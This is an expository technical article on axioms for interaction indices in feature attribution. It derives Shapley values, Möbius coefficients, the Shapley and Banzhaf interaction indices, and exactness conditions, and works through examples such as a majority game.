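# Axioms for higher-order interaction indices in feature attribution

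## Features as players, the Shapley value and the Möbius coefficients

Feature attribution, a branch of explainable machine learning, divides a single model prediction among the features of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. Each feature gets a number for its part in the output. A common rule for the division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. One number per feature cannot show that two features matter only in combination, so interaction indices also score pairs, triples and larger sets of features, up to a maximum size ℓ, called the order of explanation.

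Researchers have proposed several interaction indices, which can give different values for the same model, sometimes with different signs. Each index is based on axioms, which are conditions that a scoring rule has to meet. Shapley's axioms allow exactly one rule for single features, but *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) notes that they allow more than one when sets of features also receive scores. The designers of each index therefore add a condition of their own, and much of the debate is about whether there is a good reason to prefer one of these conditions over another. All the indices use a function that gives the model's output for every set of features, and a way of writing that function as a sum of simple pieces.

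### From a model to a game

Measuring a feature's contribution requires the model's output without that feature, but most models cannot run with a missing input. Explanation methods therefore simulate the removal. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that do this. Some replace the feature with a neutral value, others average the output over many possible values, and a few train a separate model for every subset of the features.

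The simplest version uses a baseline, a second input x′ that stands for "nothing there". Write N for the set of all n features, f for the model and x for the input whose prediction needs explaining. For each set S of features, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, run the model on a hybrid input:

v(S) = f(values of x for the features in S, values of x′ for all the others)

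In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) studied a network that scores the sentiment of movie reviews. They removed a word by setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. For a model of house prices, they replaced a removed feature with its average over the training data.

The function v is the value function. The literature also calls it the game, because it has the same form as a cooperative game in which the features are players and v(S) is what the players in S achieve together. It consists of 2ⁿ numbers, one for each subset of N. Suppose, for example, that a sentiment model gives the phrase "not good" a score of −0.5, "good" alone 0.7, "not" alone −0.1, and the empty phrase 0. These four numbers fully define the game, and an interaction index is calculated using only them.

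Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. They list three usual versions: a single fixed baseline, an average over baselines drawn from some distribution, and the average prediction given the known values of the features in S. These can lead to different scores for the same prediction, and there is disagreement about which to use. The axioms for interaction indices apply after v is chosen.

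### Joint effects and sums of ANDs

The basic measure of a joint effect is the discrete derivative. For a single feature i and a context C, meaning a set of other features already present, it is the change in output when i arrives:

Δ_i v(C) = v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)

For two features i and j it is the change in that change. Take the effect of i when j is present, and subtract the effect of i when j is absent:

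Δ_ij v(C) = v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C ∪ {j}) + v(C)

If i makes the same difference with or without j, the result is zero. It is positive when each feature raises the other's contribution in that context and negative when each lowers it. For "not good" with nothing else present, the derivative is −0.5 − (−0.1) − 0.7 + 0 = −1.1. The two words' separate scores add up to a mildly positive 0.6, but the phrase scores −0.5, which is 1.1 lower.

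Applying the single-feature step once for each member of a larger set S, in any order, gives the derivative for S, which is an alternating sum. Here and below, lower-case letters stand for set sizes, so s is the number of features in S and l the number in L.

Δ_S v(C) = the sum, over all subsets L of S, of (−1)^(s−l) v(C ∪ L)

A discrete derivative depends on its context, and one set S has 2^(n−s) possible contexts. The context with nothing in it is special. The derivative of T in the empty context is the Möbius coefficient of T:

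a(T) = the sum, over all subsets L of T, of (−1)^(t−l) v(L)

In the example, a({not}) = −0.1, a({good}) = 0.7 and a({not, good}) = −1.1. These add up to −0.5, the score of the full phrase. Most of the theory that follows depends on the reason for this equality.

Call a value function the AND of T if it is 1 when all features of T are present and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call it a unanimity game, since nothing happens until every member of T joins. The claim is that any value function v whatsoever is a weighted sum of ANDs, with exactly one possible choice of weights. To see why, try to find weights a(T) that work. The AND of T contributes to v(S) only if S contains T, so the weights have to satisfy, for every S,

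v(S) = the sum of a(T) over all subsets T of S.

We can solve these equations in order of set size, starting with a(∅) = v(∅). For a single feature, v({i}) = a(∅) + a({i}), so a({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, the only remaining unknown is a({i, j}), which equals v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). Once every smaller set has its weight, the equation for S has only one unknown, a(S). A solution therefore always exists and is unique, and writing it out gives the alternating sum above. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens express the same fact in terms of polynomials in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*. If each feature is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, every v is a unique polynomial in which no variable has an exponent above 1, and a(T) is the coefficient of the product of the variables in T.

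Game theorists also call the coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend a(T) is what the group T produces beyond what its smaller subgroups already produce. A negative dividend means that T produces less than the sum of its smaller subgroups' dividends.

The Möbius coefficients also determine the derivatives in every other context. For S and C with no member in common, Grabisch and colleagues give

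Δ_S v(C) = the sum of a(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of C.

We only need to check this for the AND of a set R. If S has a member outside R, adding that member changes nothing, so the derivative is zero. If S lies inside R, the only term of the alternating sum that can be nonzero is the one with all of S present, which is 1 exactly when S and C together cover R. The derivative in a large context C therefore adds the coefficients of larger sets containing S to the coefficient of S. Much of the disagreement between interaction indices comes from how they weight these contexts.

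The coefficients still depend on the choice of v. For example, a model that multiplies two numbers outputs 8 for the input (2, 4). With the baseline (0, 0), the pair has coefficient 8 and each single feature has coefficient 0. With the baseline (1, 1), the four values of v are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the pair's coefficient is 8 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 3.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value gives one score to each feature. Four axioms determine it, here in the form that suits attribution:

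- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in the others.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v, whatever else is present, scores zero.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them receive equal scores.
- Completeness: the scores of all features sum to v(N) − v(∅). In game theory the name is efficiency.

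Sundararajan and Najmi regard completeness as part of the problem itself, because the task is to divide the entire difference between the prediction and the baseline output among the features. They defend linearity by arguing that an attribution forces a linear form on the model, and so should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

The proof that only one rule meets all four axioms is short once v is a sum of ANDs. The lecture notes of the game theorist Sergiu Hart sketch it: Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, begins with the AND of a single non-empty set T with t members. A feature outside T never changes the output, so dummy gives it zero. Now take two features inside T. Adding either one to a set that lacks both leaves the output at 0, since the other is still missing, so the two make the same difference everywhere and symmetry gives them equal scores.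 By completeness the scores sum to 1. Each member of T must therefore receive 1/t. Any v is a weighted sum of ANDs, and linearity extends the result to it:

Shapley value of i = the sum of a(T)/t over all sets T that contain i

This formula satisfies the axioms, so such a rule exists. The attributions are linear in v because the coefficients are. If feature i never changes v, every coefficient of a set containing i is a derivative involving i and is therefore zero, so i receives zero. Features that are interchangeable in v have matching coefficients and so receive equal attributions. Finally, the formula splits each a(T) into t equal parts, one for each feature in T, and the coefficients of all non-empty sets sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the attributions do too.

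In the two-word example, the Shapley value splits the coefficient of −1.1 equally, giving −0.55 to each word. "Not" scores −0.1 − 0.55 = −0.65 and "good" scores 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15. The scores sum to −0.5, as completeness requires.

Many authors require only additivity, where the scores in v + w are the sums of the scores in v and in w. This is enough because, as Hart points out, the other three axioms already force a score of c/t on each member for c times an AND. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley merged dummy and completeness into one axiom and stated symmetry as a condition on relabelling, so that renaming the players only renames the scores. He proved his theorem for superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by joining, according to the abstract of *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*. Models often break that condition ("not"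 and "good" lose 1.1 by joining), so attribution needs the version for all games, which Hart states.

Most textbooks write the Shapley value without Möbius coefficients, as an average of marginal contributions:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The weights come from adding the features one at a time in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely, and crediting each feature with the change in v when it is added. The fraction in the formula is the probability that the features added before i are exactly the members of S. The AND of T again shows why the two formulas agree. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of T is added, and each of the t members is equally likely to be last, so each gets an expected credit of 1/t.

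Several interaction indices use a continuous extension of v. Suppose that feature i is present with probability xᵢ, independently of the others. The expected value of v is then a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ, the sum over all T of a(T) times the product of the xᵢ for i in T. This polynomial is the multilinear extension of v, which Guillermo Owen introduced to game theory in 1972. Where all the probabilities equal a common value x, its partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is the sum of a(T)x^(t−1) over the sets T containing i. Since the integral of x^(t−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/t, integrating this derivative along the diagonal from x = 0 (all features absent) to x = 1 (all present) gives the Shapley value of i.

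### Two small games

The AND of T is one of two games that together are enough to show most of the differences between interaction indices. Its only non-zero Möbius coefficient is a(T) = 1, so it models a pure joint effect of t features. An index that satisfies the linearity axiom is completely determined by its scores on ANDs.

The other is the majority of three features, which Dhamdhere and colleagues use to compare indices. The value v is 1 when at least two of the three features are present and 0 otherwise. A fraud filter that raises an alarm on any two of three warning signs would behave this way. Since v is 0 for any single feature, the single-feature coefficients are 0. Each pair has coefficient 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With all three features present, the pairs' coefficients add up to 3 but the output is only 1, so the triple's coefficient is a({1, 2, 3}) = 1 − 3 = −2.

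Each feature belongs to two pairs and to the triple, so its Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. This also follows from symmetry and completeness alone, since each feature's Shapley value is 1/3 in any three-feature game that treats the features alike and rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish between such games. The table compares majority with three others: an additive game in which each feature adds 1/3, the OR of the three features, whose output is 1 when any of them is present, and the AND of all three.

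| Game | Output with 0, 1, 2, 3 features present | Coefficient of each single, each pair, the triple | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1/3 |
| Majority | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, −2 | 1/3 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |

The three scores of 1/3 do not determine the filter's output when one warning sign is removed. Adding the two remaining scores gives 2/3, which is correct only for the additive game. The output stays at 1 under majority and drops to 0 under AND. The scores also do not show how many signs must be present before the filter reacts at all.

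In the majority game, whether features 1 and 2 reinforce or replace each other also depends on whether feature 3 is present, which no single-feature score can express. When feature 3 is absent, a majority requires both features 1 and 2, and their discrete derivative is 1. When feature 3 is present, either of them is enough to complete a majority, and the derivative is v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 3}) − v({2, 3}) + v({3}) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. An index that gives the pair one score has to combine the +1 and the −1, and an explanation that stops at pairs has no separate term for the three-way coefficient of −2.

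## Why the Shapley axioms no longer single out one index

An explanation of the AND of three features that stops at pairs has six scores, three for single features and three for pairs. The game's only non-zero coefficient is a 1 that belongs to the triple. The triple gets no score, so the 1 must be divided among the six smaller sets. When only single features get scores, symmetry and completeness determine the division. But renaming features can't turn a single feature into a pair, so symmetry only makes the three single-feature scores equal to one another and the three pair scores equal to one another. Completeness fixes the total, but none of the axioms determines how much goes to single features and how much to pairs.

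### The four axioms for sets

Write I_S(v) for the score that an index gives to a non-empty set S of at most ℓ features. Shapley's axioms then become:

- Linearity: I_S(αv + βu) = α I_S(v) + β I_S(u), for any value functions v and u and any numbers α and β.
- Dummy: if feature i never changes v, then I_S(v) = 0 for every S that contains i.
- Symmetry: renaming the features only renames the scores. If a permutation π turns v into the game πv, with πv(πC) = v(C) for every set C, then the score of πS in πv equals the score of S in v.
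- Completeness: the scores of all non-empty sets up to size ℓ sum to v(N) − v(∅).

Some papers use a broader dummy axiom. Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, work with games where v(∅) = 0 and also count i as a dummy when it adds the same amount, v({i}), to every set. Such a feature must score v({i}), and every larger set that contains it must score zero. Given the other axioms, the broader axiom adds no new requirement. Subtracting v({i}) times the AND of {i} from the game leaves a game in which i changes nothing. In the AND of {i}, every other feature is a dummy, so only {i} can have a nonzero score, and completeness makes that score 1.

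Completeness also has an older, narrower meaning. *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, uses an efficiency axiom that requires the scores of single players to sum to v(N), whatever scores the pairs and triples receive. Dhamdhere and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues use the version above, which includes every scored set in the sum.

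Symmetry also has two versions, invariance under renaming and equal treatment. Tsai and colleagues use equal treatment: if i and j make the same difference to every set that contains neither, then T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j} have the same score for every T that contains neither. Invariance under renaming implies this, because swapping i and j leaves such a game unchanged. The converse is false. The rule that gives every set the score v({1, 2}) is linear and satisfies equal treatment, since all sets in a game get the same score. But every score is 1 in the AND of {1, 2} and 0 in the AND of {3, 4}, even though renaming the features turns one game into the other. Equal treatment only constrains scores within one game, so on its own it does not relate scores in the AND of T to scores in the AND of another set of the same size.

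That rule breaks the dummy axiom, since it gives feature 3 a score of 1 in the AND of {1, 2}. For scores of single features, Malawski (2002), in *Equal treatment, symmetry and Banzhaf value axiomatizations*, showed that the two versions of symmetry coincide when linearity and the dummy property hold. In a 2020 note, Malawski found that additivity with either the null player property or efficiency is enough for them to coincide.

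Linearity and dummy make the two versions of symmetry equivalent for sets too. Let R be a set containing neither i nor j, and add the AND of R ∪ {i} to the AND of R ∪ {j}. In this sum i and j are interchangeable, so Q ∪ {i} and Q ∪ {j} score the same for any Q inside R. By the dummy axiom, Q ∪ {i} gets its score entirely from the first AND and Q ∪ {j} entirely from the second. Within one AND, equal treatment already gives all subsets of the same size the same score, so the two ANDs give the same score to subsets of the same size. Any set of t features can be turned into any other by exchanging one member at a time, so this holds for the ANDs of any two such sets. The counts below therefore hold under either version of symmetry.

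### An index as a table of shares

Leave completeness aside for a moment. Linearity again reduces the problem to ANDs. In the AND of T, a set S with a member outside T scores zero, because that member is a dummy. If S lies inside T, its score can depend only on the two sizes s and t, because a permutation can carry any such pair of sets to any other pair with the same sizes. Call this score the share w(s,t). For every value function,

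I_S(v) = the sum of w(s,t) a(T) over all sets T that contain S.

Conversely, any table of numbers w(s,t) gives an index that satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry, for the same reasons that the Shapley formula does. These indices therefore correspond one-to-one with tables that have one entry for each t from 1 to n and each s from 1 to the smaller of ℓ and t. For ℓ = 1, the Shapley value is the table w(1,t) = 1/t.

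Grabisch and Roubens describe the same class of indices through discrete derivatives:

I_S(v) = the sum of p(s,c) Δ_S v(C) over all sets C that share no member with S.

The proof first uses linearity to write each score as a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ values of v. For each member i of S, the dummy axiom then makes the weights on C and C ∪ {i} equal and opposite, which groups the values into derivatives. With symmetry, the remaining weights p(s,c) depend only on the sizes of S and the context C.

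To pass from these weights to the shares, apply the formula to the AND of T. The derivative for S is 1 when C contains all the rest of T and 0 otherwise. Such a context consists of the t − s remaining members of T and some number k of the n − t features outside T, so

w(s,t) = the sum, for k from 0 to n − t, of (n − t choose k) p(s, t − s + k).

When t = n, the sum has one term, which gives p(s, n − s) directly. Each smaller t adds one unknown, so the shares also determine the weights.

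*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls any rule of this form a cardinal interaction index and presents one sampling method for the whole class. Each run of the model on a set C contributes to the score of every S, with a weight that depends only on the sizes of S, C and their overlap. Switching to another index changes these weights but not the model runs needed.

Fujimoto and colleagues list the shares of five indices from game theory. The table also shows what each index gives for the AND of three features when the explanation includes no interactions larger than pairs.

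| Index | Share w(s,t) | Each single, each pair | Sum of the six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 1 if s = t, otherwise 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/(t − s + 1) | 1/3, 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index (all contexts weigh the same) | 1/2^(t−s) | 1/4, 1/2 | 9/4 |
| Chaining interaction index | s/t | 1/3, 2/3 | 3 |
| Co-Möbius transform (only the context with all other features present counts) | 1 | 1, 1 | 6 |

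Completeness requires a sum of 1, so none of the five is complete at this order. The Shapley and chaining indices still satisfy the older efficiency axiom, because their three single-feature scores sum to 1.

### Counting the free choices

Completeness for the AND of T requires the scores of its subsets to sum to 1. There are (t choose s) subsets of size s, each with the score w(s,t), which gives one equation for each t:

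the sum, for s from 1 to min(ℓ,t), of (t choose s) w(s,t) = 1.

These equations are also sufficient, because if they hold, the scores for any v sum to the total of a(T) over all non-empty T, which is v(N) − v(∅). Each share appears in exactly one equation, so for each t there is one equation in min(ℓ,t) unknowns, which leaves min(ℓ,t) − 1 of them free.

At ℓ = 1, no numbers remain free for any t, which recovers Shapley's theorem. At ℓ = 2, none remain free for t = 1 and one remains free for each t from 2 to n, for a total of n − 1. For general ℓ, the total is (ℓ − 1)(2n − ℓ)/2. For example, with ten features and scores up to triples (n = 10, ℓ = 3), t = 2 leaves one free number and each t from 3 to 10 leaves two, for a total of 17.

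For the AND of three features at ℓ = 2, write x for the score of each single feature and y for the score of each pair. The only condition is

3x + 3y = 1.

Several choices of x and y satisfy all four axioms. Setting x = 1/3 and y = 0 gives each feature its Shapley value and reports no interaction. Setting x = 0 and y = 1/3 assigns the whole value to the pairs. The values x = y = 1/6 also qualify, and so do x = 1 and y = −2/3, which would make every pair of features appear to interfere in a game of pure cooperation.

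The axioms still rule out many indices, though. The next table lists the number of free parameters left after each condition is added, at ℓ = 2, for three features and for 15, the number of words per movie review in one of Tsai and colleagues' experiments. The last row adds the condition from the next subsection.

| Conditions so far | n = 3 | n = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 48 | 3,932,160 |
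| and dummy | 18 | 1,105,920 |
| and symmetry | 5 | 29 |
| and completeness | 2 | 14 |
| and exactness for low-order games | 1 | 13 |

The first row is the number of scored sets times the 2ⁿ values of v. The second counts one weight for each pairing of a scored set with one of its contexts. Symmetry reduces the count by the largest factor, from more than a million weights to 29 shares for the 15-word review.

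### Exactness for low-order games

The four axioms still allow some indices that are hard to defend. For the phrase "not good", an explanation with ℓ = 2 has room for all three coefficients, including the pair's −1.1, which made the phrase negative. But the axioms allow w(1,2) = 1/2 and w(2,2) = 0, and an index with these shares gives each word its Shapley value and the pair a score of zero.

A natural remedy is to require exactness for value functions of low order. Tsai and colleagues use "order" for the size of the largest set S with a non-zero Möbius coefficient a(S). If the order of v is at most ℓ, exactness requires I_S(v) = a(S) for every scored set S. A reader could then recover the model's output for any set of features by adding v(∅) and the scores of all the set's non-empty subsets.

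On the table of shares, exactness means w(t,t) = 1 and w(s,t) = 0 for s < t, for every t up to ℓ. These values already satisfy the completeness equations for t ≤ ℓ, so no conflict arises, and nothing remains free there. For each of the n − ℓ larger values of t there are still ℓ shares and one equation. The number of free choices is therefore

(ℓ − 1)(n − ℓ).

Exactness removes t − 1 free numbers for each t up to ℓ, or ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2 in total. Subtracting this total from (ℓ − 1)(2n − ℓ)/2 leaves (ℓ − 1)(n − ℓ), the same answer as before. All the remaining free numbers determine how to divide the coefficients of sets larger than ℓ, which have no terms of their own in the explanation.

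When ℓ = n, no set has more than ℓ features, and the index must equal the Möbius coefficients. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for features with continuous values without assuming exactness. Its baseline test axiom gives S a score of zero if varying only the features in S, with all others at the baseline, never changes the output. For the AND of the features in T, this axiom gives zero to every proper subset of T, the dummy axiom gives zero to every set with a feature outside T, and completeness then gives T the full value of 1. Complete and exact indices therefore disagree only because the explanation is limited to sets of at most ℓ features, with ℓ < n.

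Exactness rules out Shapley values as the scores of single features whenever ℓ is at least 2. In the AND of two features, the Shapley value of each is 1/2, whereas exactness requires 0 for each and 1 for the pair. Someone who wants a feature's own score to include its part in joint effects will reject exactness. The Shapley interaction index, which rests on the recursive axiom, keeps the Shapley values but satisfies neither exactness nor completeness.

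### What one free number can do

For three features and ℓ = 2, exactness leaves one free number, the score x of each single feature in the AND of three. Each pair in that game then scores 1/3 − x. In the majority game, each pair has coefficient 1 and the triple has −2, so each single feature scores −2x and each pair scores 1 − 2(1/3 − x) = 1/3 + 2x. These six scores sum to 1 for any x, but a pair's score is positive if x is above −1/6, zero if x equals −1/6 and negative if x is below it. Published indices differ in their value of x. By the formulas in Tsai and colleagues, the Shapley–Taylor index has x = 0 and gives each pair in the majority game 1/3, while Faith-Shap, which rests on a best-fit condition called faithfulness, has x = −1/6 and gives each pair zero.

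One further condition would remove the choice by forcing x = 0. Fujimoto and colleagues require that no single feature score below zero in a monotone game, one where adding a feature never lowers the output. If x is negative, single features score below zero in the AND of three. If x is positive, consider the game that is 1 when feature 1 is present together with at least one of features 2 and 3. It is monotone, and its coefficients are 1 for {1, 2}, 1 for {1, 3} and −1 for the triple. Exactness makes the pairs' coefficients contribute nothing to single features, so feature 2 scores −x, which is below zero.

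The argument extends to any number of features. Fujimoto and colleagues show that monotonicity makes every weight p(1,c) non-negative. Exactness requires w(1,2) = 0, and w(1,2) is the sum of all the weights p(1,c) with c ≥ 1, each multiplied by a positive number, so all of these weights must be zero. Single features therefore receive nothing from larger sets, and completeness divides the coefficient of each larger set equally among its pairs. The result is the Shapley–Taylor index at ℓ = 2, derived without the interaction distribution axiom that its designers added.

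However, monotonicity probably should not carry this much weight in judging a pairwise explanation. The condition comes from a setting in which a player's score is its whole value in the game. In a complete explanation with pairs, a feature also contributes through the pairs that contain it. For the AND of three features, Faith-Shap gives each pair a score of 1/2. These scores sum to 3/2, but the output is only 1, so each single feature gets −1/6 to correct the excess. This negative score does not mean that the feature lowers the output.

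## The recursive axiom and the Shapley interaction index

Game theorists did not start from completeness when they first scored pairs. They kept the Shapley value as the measure of each single player and looked for a separate number to measure how much two players affect each other. Fujimoto and colleagues trace the idea to Owen's 1972 paper, the same one that introduced the multilinear extension. Owen's index for a pair averages its discrete derivative over all contexts:

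I_{i,j}(v) = the sum, over all sets C without i and j, of [c! (n − c − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · Δ_ij v(C)

Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered this formula in 1993, using ideas from multiattribute utility theory, the study of choices judged on several criteria. Grabisch extended it to sets of any size in 1997. Roubens had proposed a similar index in 1996, based on the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value that gives every context the same weight. Grabisch and Roubens published the first axioms for both indices in the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 1999.

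### Two versions of the axiom

Grabisch and Roubens begin with linearity, symmetry and the broader dummy axiom. Nothing in these axioms connects a pair's score with the scores of its members. The recursive axiom makes the connection by comparing two smaller games, one where feature j is always absent and one where it is always present. For every set C of the other features,

v⁻ʲ(C) = v(C)

v⁺ʲ(C) = v(C ∪ {j}) − v({j})

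Subtracting v({j}) only keeps the output for the empty set at zero, as game theorists require, and changes no score. Write S∖j for the set S without j. The recursive axiom requires, for every S with at least two members and every j in S,

I_S(v) = I_{S∖j}(v⁺ʲ) − I_{S∖j}(v⁻ʲ).

Under the recursive axiom, the interaction of features i and j is the score of i when j is always present minus the score of i when j is always absent. The phrase "not good" has only two features, so this difference equals the discrete derivative, −1.1.

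In the majority game, with Shapley values as the single-feature scores, the recursive axiom gives the pair of features 1 and 3 a score of zero. If feature 3 is always absent, the output is the AND of features 1 and 2, and if it is always present, the output is their OR. Feature 1 scores 1/2 in both cases, and the pair's score is the difference between the two. However, the pair's discrete derivative is 1 when feature 2 is absent and −1 when it is present. Fujimoto and colleagues warn against reading such a zero as an absence of interaction, since it only means that the joint effects cancel on average. The triple scores −2, because the pair of features 1 and 2 scores −1 in the OR and 1 in the AND.

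Grabisch and Roubens also state a version that relies on merging features. Let [S] be a single feature that stands for all of S, and let v_[S] be the game in which [S] replaces the members of S. For a pair, the axiom is

I_{i,j}(v) = I_[ij](v_[ij]) − I_i(v⁻ʲ) − I_j(v⁻ⁱ).

The reasoning is that two features that help each other should be worth more as one merged feature than the sum of what each is worth without the other. The interaction is the excess. In the majority game, features 1 and 2 merged make a majority on their own and score 1, while each of them scores 1/2 when the other is absent, so the excess is again zero. For a larger set, the axiom subtracts the score of every smaller subset:

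I_S(v) = I_[S](v_[S]) − the sum, over all non-empty proper subsets K of S, of I_K(v with the rest of S absent).

The two versions are equivalent if linearity, dummy and symmetry hold. For a pair, all the games in the comparison have n − 1 features, so symmetry gives them the same weights. The score of [ij] is a weighted sum of v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C), and the score of j without i is the same weighted sum of v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C). Subtracting the second score from the first leaves the weighted sum of v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {j}), which is the score of i when j is always present. The 1999 paper uses the label R1 for the merging version, but *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) uses it for the presence-and-absence version.

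### Why single-feature scores determine all the others

One application of the recursive axiom replaces the score of a set of s features with scores of sets of s − 1 features, in games with one feature fewer. Repeat this until only one member i of S is left. The result is

I_S(v) = the sum, over all subsets L of S∖i, of (−1)^(s−1−l) I_i(v with L always present and the rest of S∖i always absent).

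The right-hand side contains only single-feature scores, so if two indices satisfy the axiom and agree on single features in every game, they agree on every set. This argument uses no other axiom, and Fujimoto and colleagues point out that linearity, dummy and symmetry then matter only for the single-feature scores.

This proves that there is at most one extension. There may be none, because the axiom must give the same score whichever member of S is removed first. Suppose a rule scores feature 1 by what it adds to the empty set and feature 2 by what it adds to all the other features. In the majority game, the axiom then gives the pair {1, 2} a score of 1 if feature 2 is removed first and −1 if feature 1 is, so no index can extend this rule and satisfy the axiom.

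Rules that satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry never produce this conflict. Their scores are weighted sums of derivatives, and the derivatives themselves obey a recursion:

Δ_S v(C) = Δ_{S∖j} v(C ∪ {j}) − Δ_{S∖j} v(C).

The weights for S in a game with n features are therefore the weights for S∖j in a game with n − 1 features. Write p_n(s,c) for the weight on a context of c features when the game has n features in total. After s − 1 steps,

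p_n(s,c) = p_{n−s+1}(1,c).

This is the central lemma of the 1999 paper, and the order in which the members come out makes no difference to it.

The same result is even simpler in terms of shares. Take the AND of T and a set S inside T. If a member j of S is always absent, the output is always zero. If j is always present, the game becomes the AND of T∖j. So w(s,t) = w(s−1, t−1), and repeating the step gives

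w(s,t) = w(1, t − s + 1).

The first row of the table of shares, the one for single features, therefore determines all the other rows.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The Shapley value has the weights c!(n − c − 1)!/n!. Putting n − s + 1 in place of n gives the Shapley interaction index:

I_S(v) = the sum, over all sets C that share no member with S, of [c! (n − s − c)! / (n − s + 1)!] · Δ_S v(C)

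For s = 2 this is Owen's formula. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens interpret the weights as probabilities in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*. One first draws the size of the context, with every size from 0 to n − s equally likely, and then draws a set of that size at random. The score of S is the expected value of its derivative. Equivalently, one can put the features in a random order, with S as a single block, and take the features before the block as the context.

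The Shapley value gives each member of an AND of t features 1/t, so the share of a larger set is

w(s,t) = 1/(t − s + 1).

Treating S as a single block gives the same number. In the AND of T, the derivative for S is 1 only if the block comes after all the other t − s members of T. The block is equally likely to hold any of the t − s + 1 positions relative to those members, so it comes last with probability 1/(t − s + 1).

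The diagonal integral for the Shapley value also extends to sets. If we differentiate the multilinear extension once with respect to each member of S, the derivative on the diagonal is the sum of a(T)x^(t−s) over all sets T that contain S. Its integral from 0 to 1 is the Shapley interaction index. For a pair in the majority game, the derivative is 1 − 2x, so the index is zero.

Recursion does not depend on the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value of a feature is the plain average of its marginal contributions over all 2^(n−1) contexts. Its characteristic axiom is 2-efficiency, which requires the score of a merged feature [ij] to equal the sum of the scores of i and j. Merging two members of an AND of t features produces an AND of t − 1 features, so 2-efficiency means w(1,t−1) = 2w(1,t). The broader dummy axiom gives w(1,1) = 1, and each further member halves the share, so w(1,t) = 1/2^(t−1).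 Recursion extends this to

w(s,t) = 1/2^(t−s),

with the weight 1/2^(n−s) on every context. This is the Banzhaf interaction index. In the multilinear extension it is the value of the same derivative at the midpoint x = 1/2, with no integral.

The recursion also works with other definitions of a single feature's score. Defining the score as what the feature adds to the empty set produces the Möbius coefficients, and defining it as what the feature adds to the set of all other features produces the co-Möbius transform. The recursive axiom alone therefore does not determine which of these four indices to use. It fixes how the scores of sets relate to the scores of single features, so another axiom has to fix the single-feature scores.

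For the Banzhaf index, Grabisch and Roubens also gave a second set of axioms that doesn't use recursion. The first axiom extends 2-efficiency to sets. If S contains neither i nor j, the score of S ∪ {[ij]} in the merged game must equal the sum of the scores of S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j}. The second requires the score of the set of all features in the game to equal its derivative in the empty context. In terms of shares, the first condition halves w(s,t) each time t grows by one, and the second sets w(s,s) = 1. They gave no such alternative for the Shapley interaction index.

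### Partnerships in place of recursion

Fujimoto and colleagues, in 2006, supplied one. They called the recursive axiom rather technical and "tailor-made", and replaced it with conditions on groups of players that act as one. A partnership is a non-empty set P whose members have no effect until all of them are present: v(K ∪ C) = v(C) for every proper subset K of P and every set C outside P. It is a dummy partnership if, in addition, P adds the same amount v(P) to every C outside it. With v(∅) = 0, their basic axioms are:

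- Additivity: I_S(v + u) = I_S(v) + I_S(u).
- Monotonicity: no single feature scores below zero in a monotone game.
- k-monotonicity, for every k ≥ 2: if v is k-monotone, no set of 2 to k features scores below zero. A game is k-monotone when all discrete derivatives of sets of 2 to k features are at least zero in every context.
- Dummy partnership: if P is a dummy partnership, then I_P(v) = v(P), and I_{S∪P}(v) = 0 for every non-empty S outside P.

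An index satisfies these four axioms exactly when the score of each set is an expected discrete derivative:

The interaction index I_S(v) is the sum of p_S(C) Δ_S v(C) over all sets C disjoint from S, where the weights p_S(C) are nonnegative and sum to 1.

Fujimoto and colleagues call this a probabilistic interaction index. Additivity and the two monotonicity axioms together give linearity. The weights p_S(C) sum to 1 because, in the AND game of S, S is a dummy partnership with v(S) = 1 and its derivative is 1 in every context. To show that no weight is negative, they construct, for each S and C, a game where the derivative of S is 1 in context C and 0 in all others, and no derivative of a smaller set is negative. The score of S in this game is p_S(C), which cannot be negative under the monotonicity axioms.

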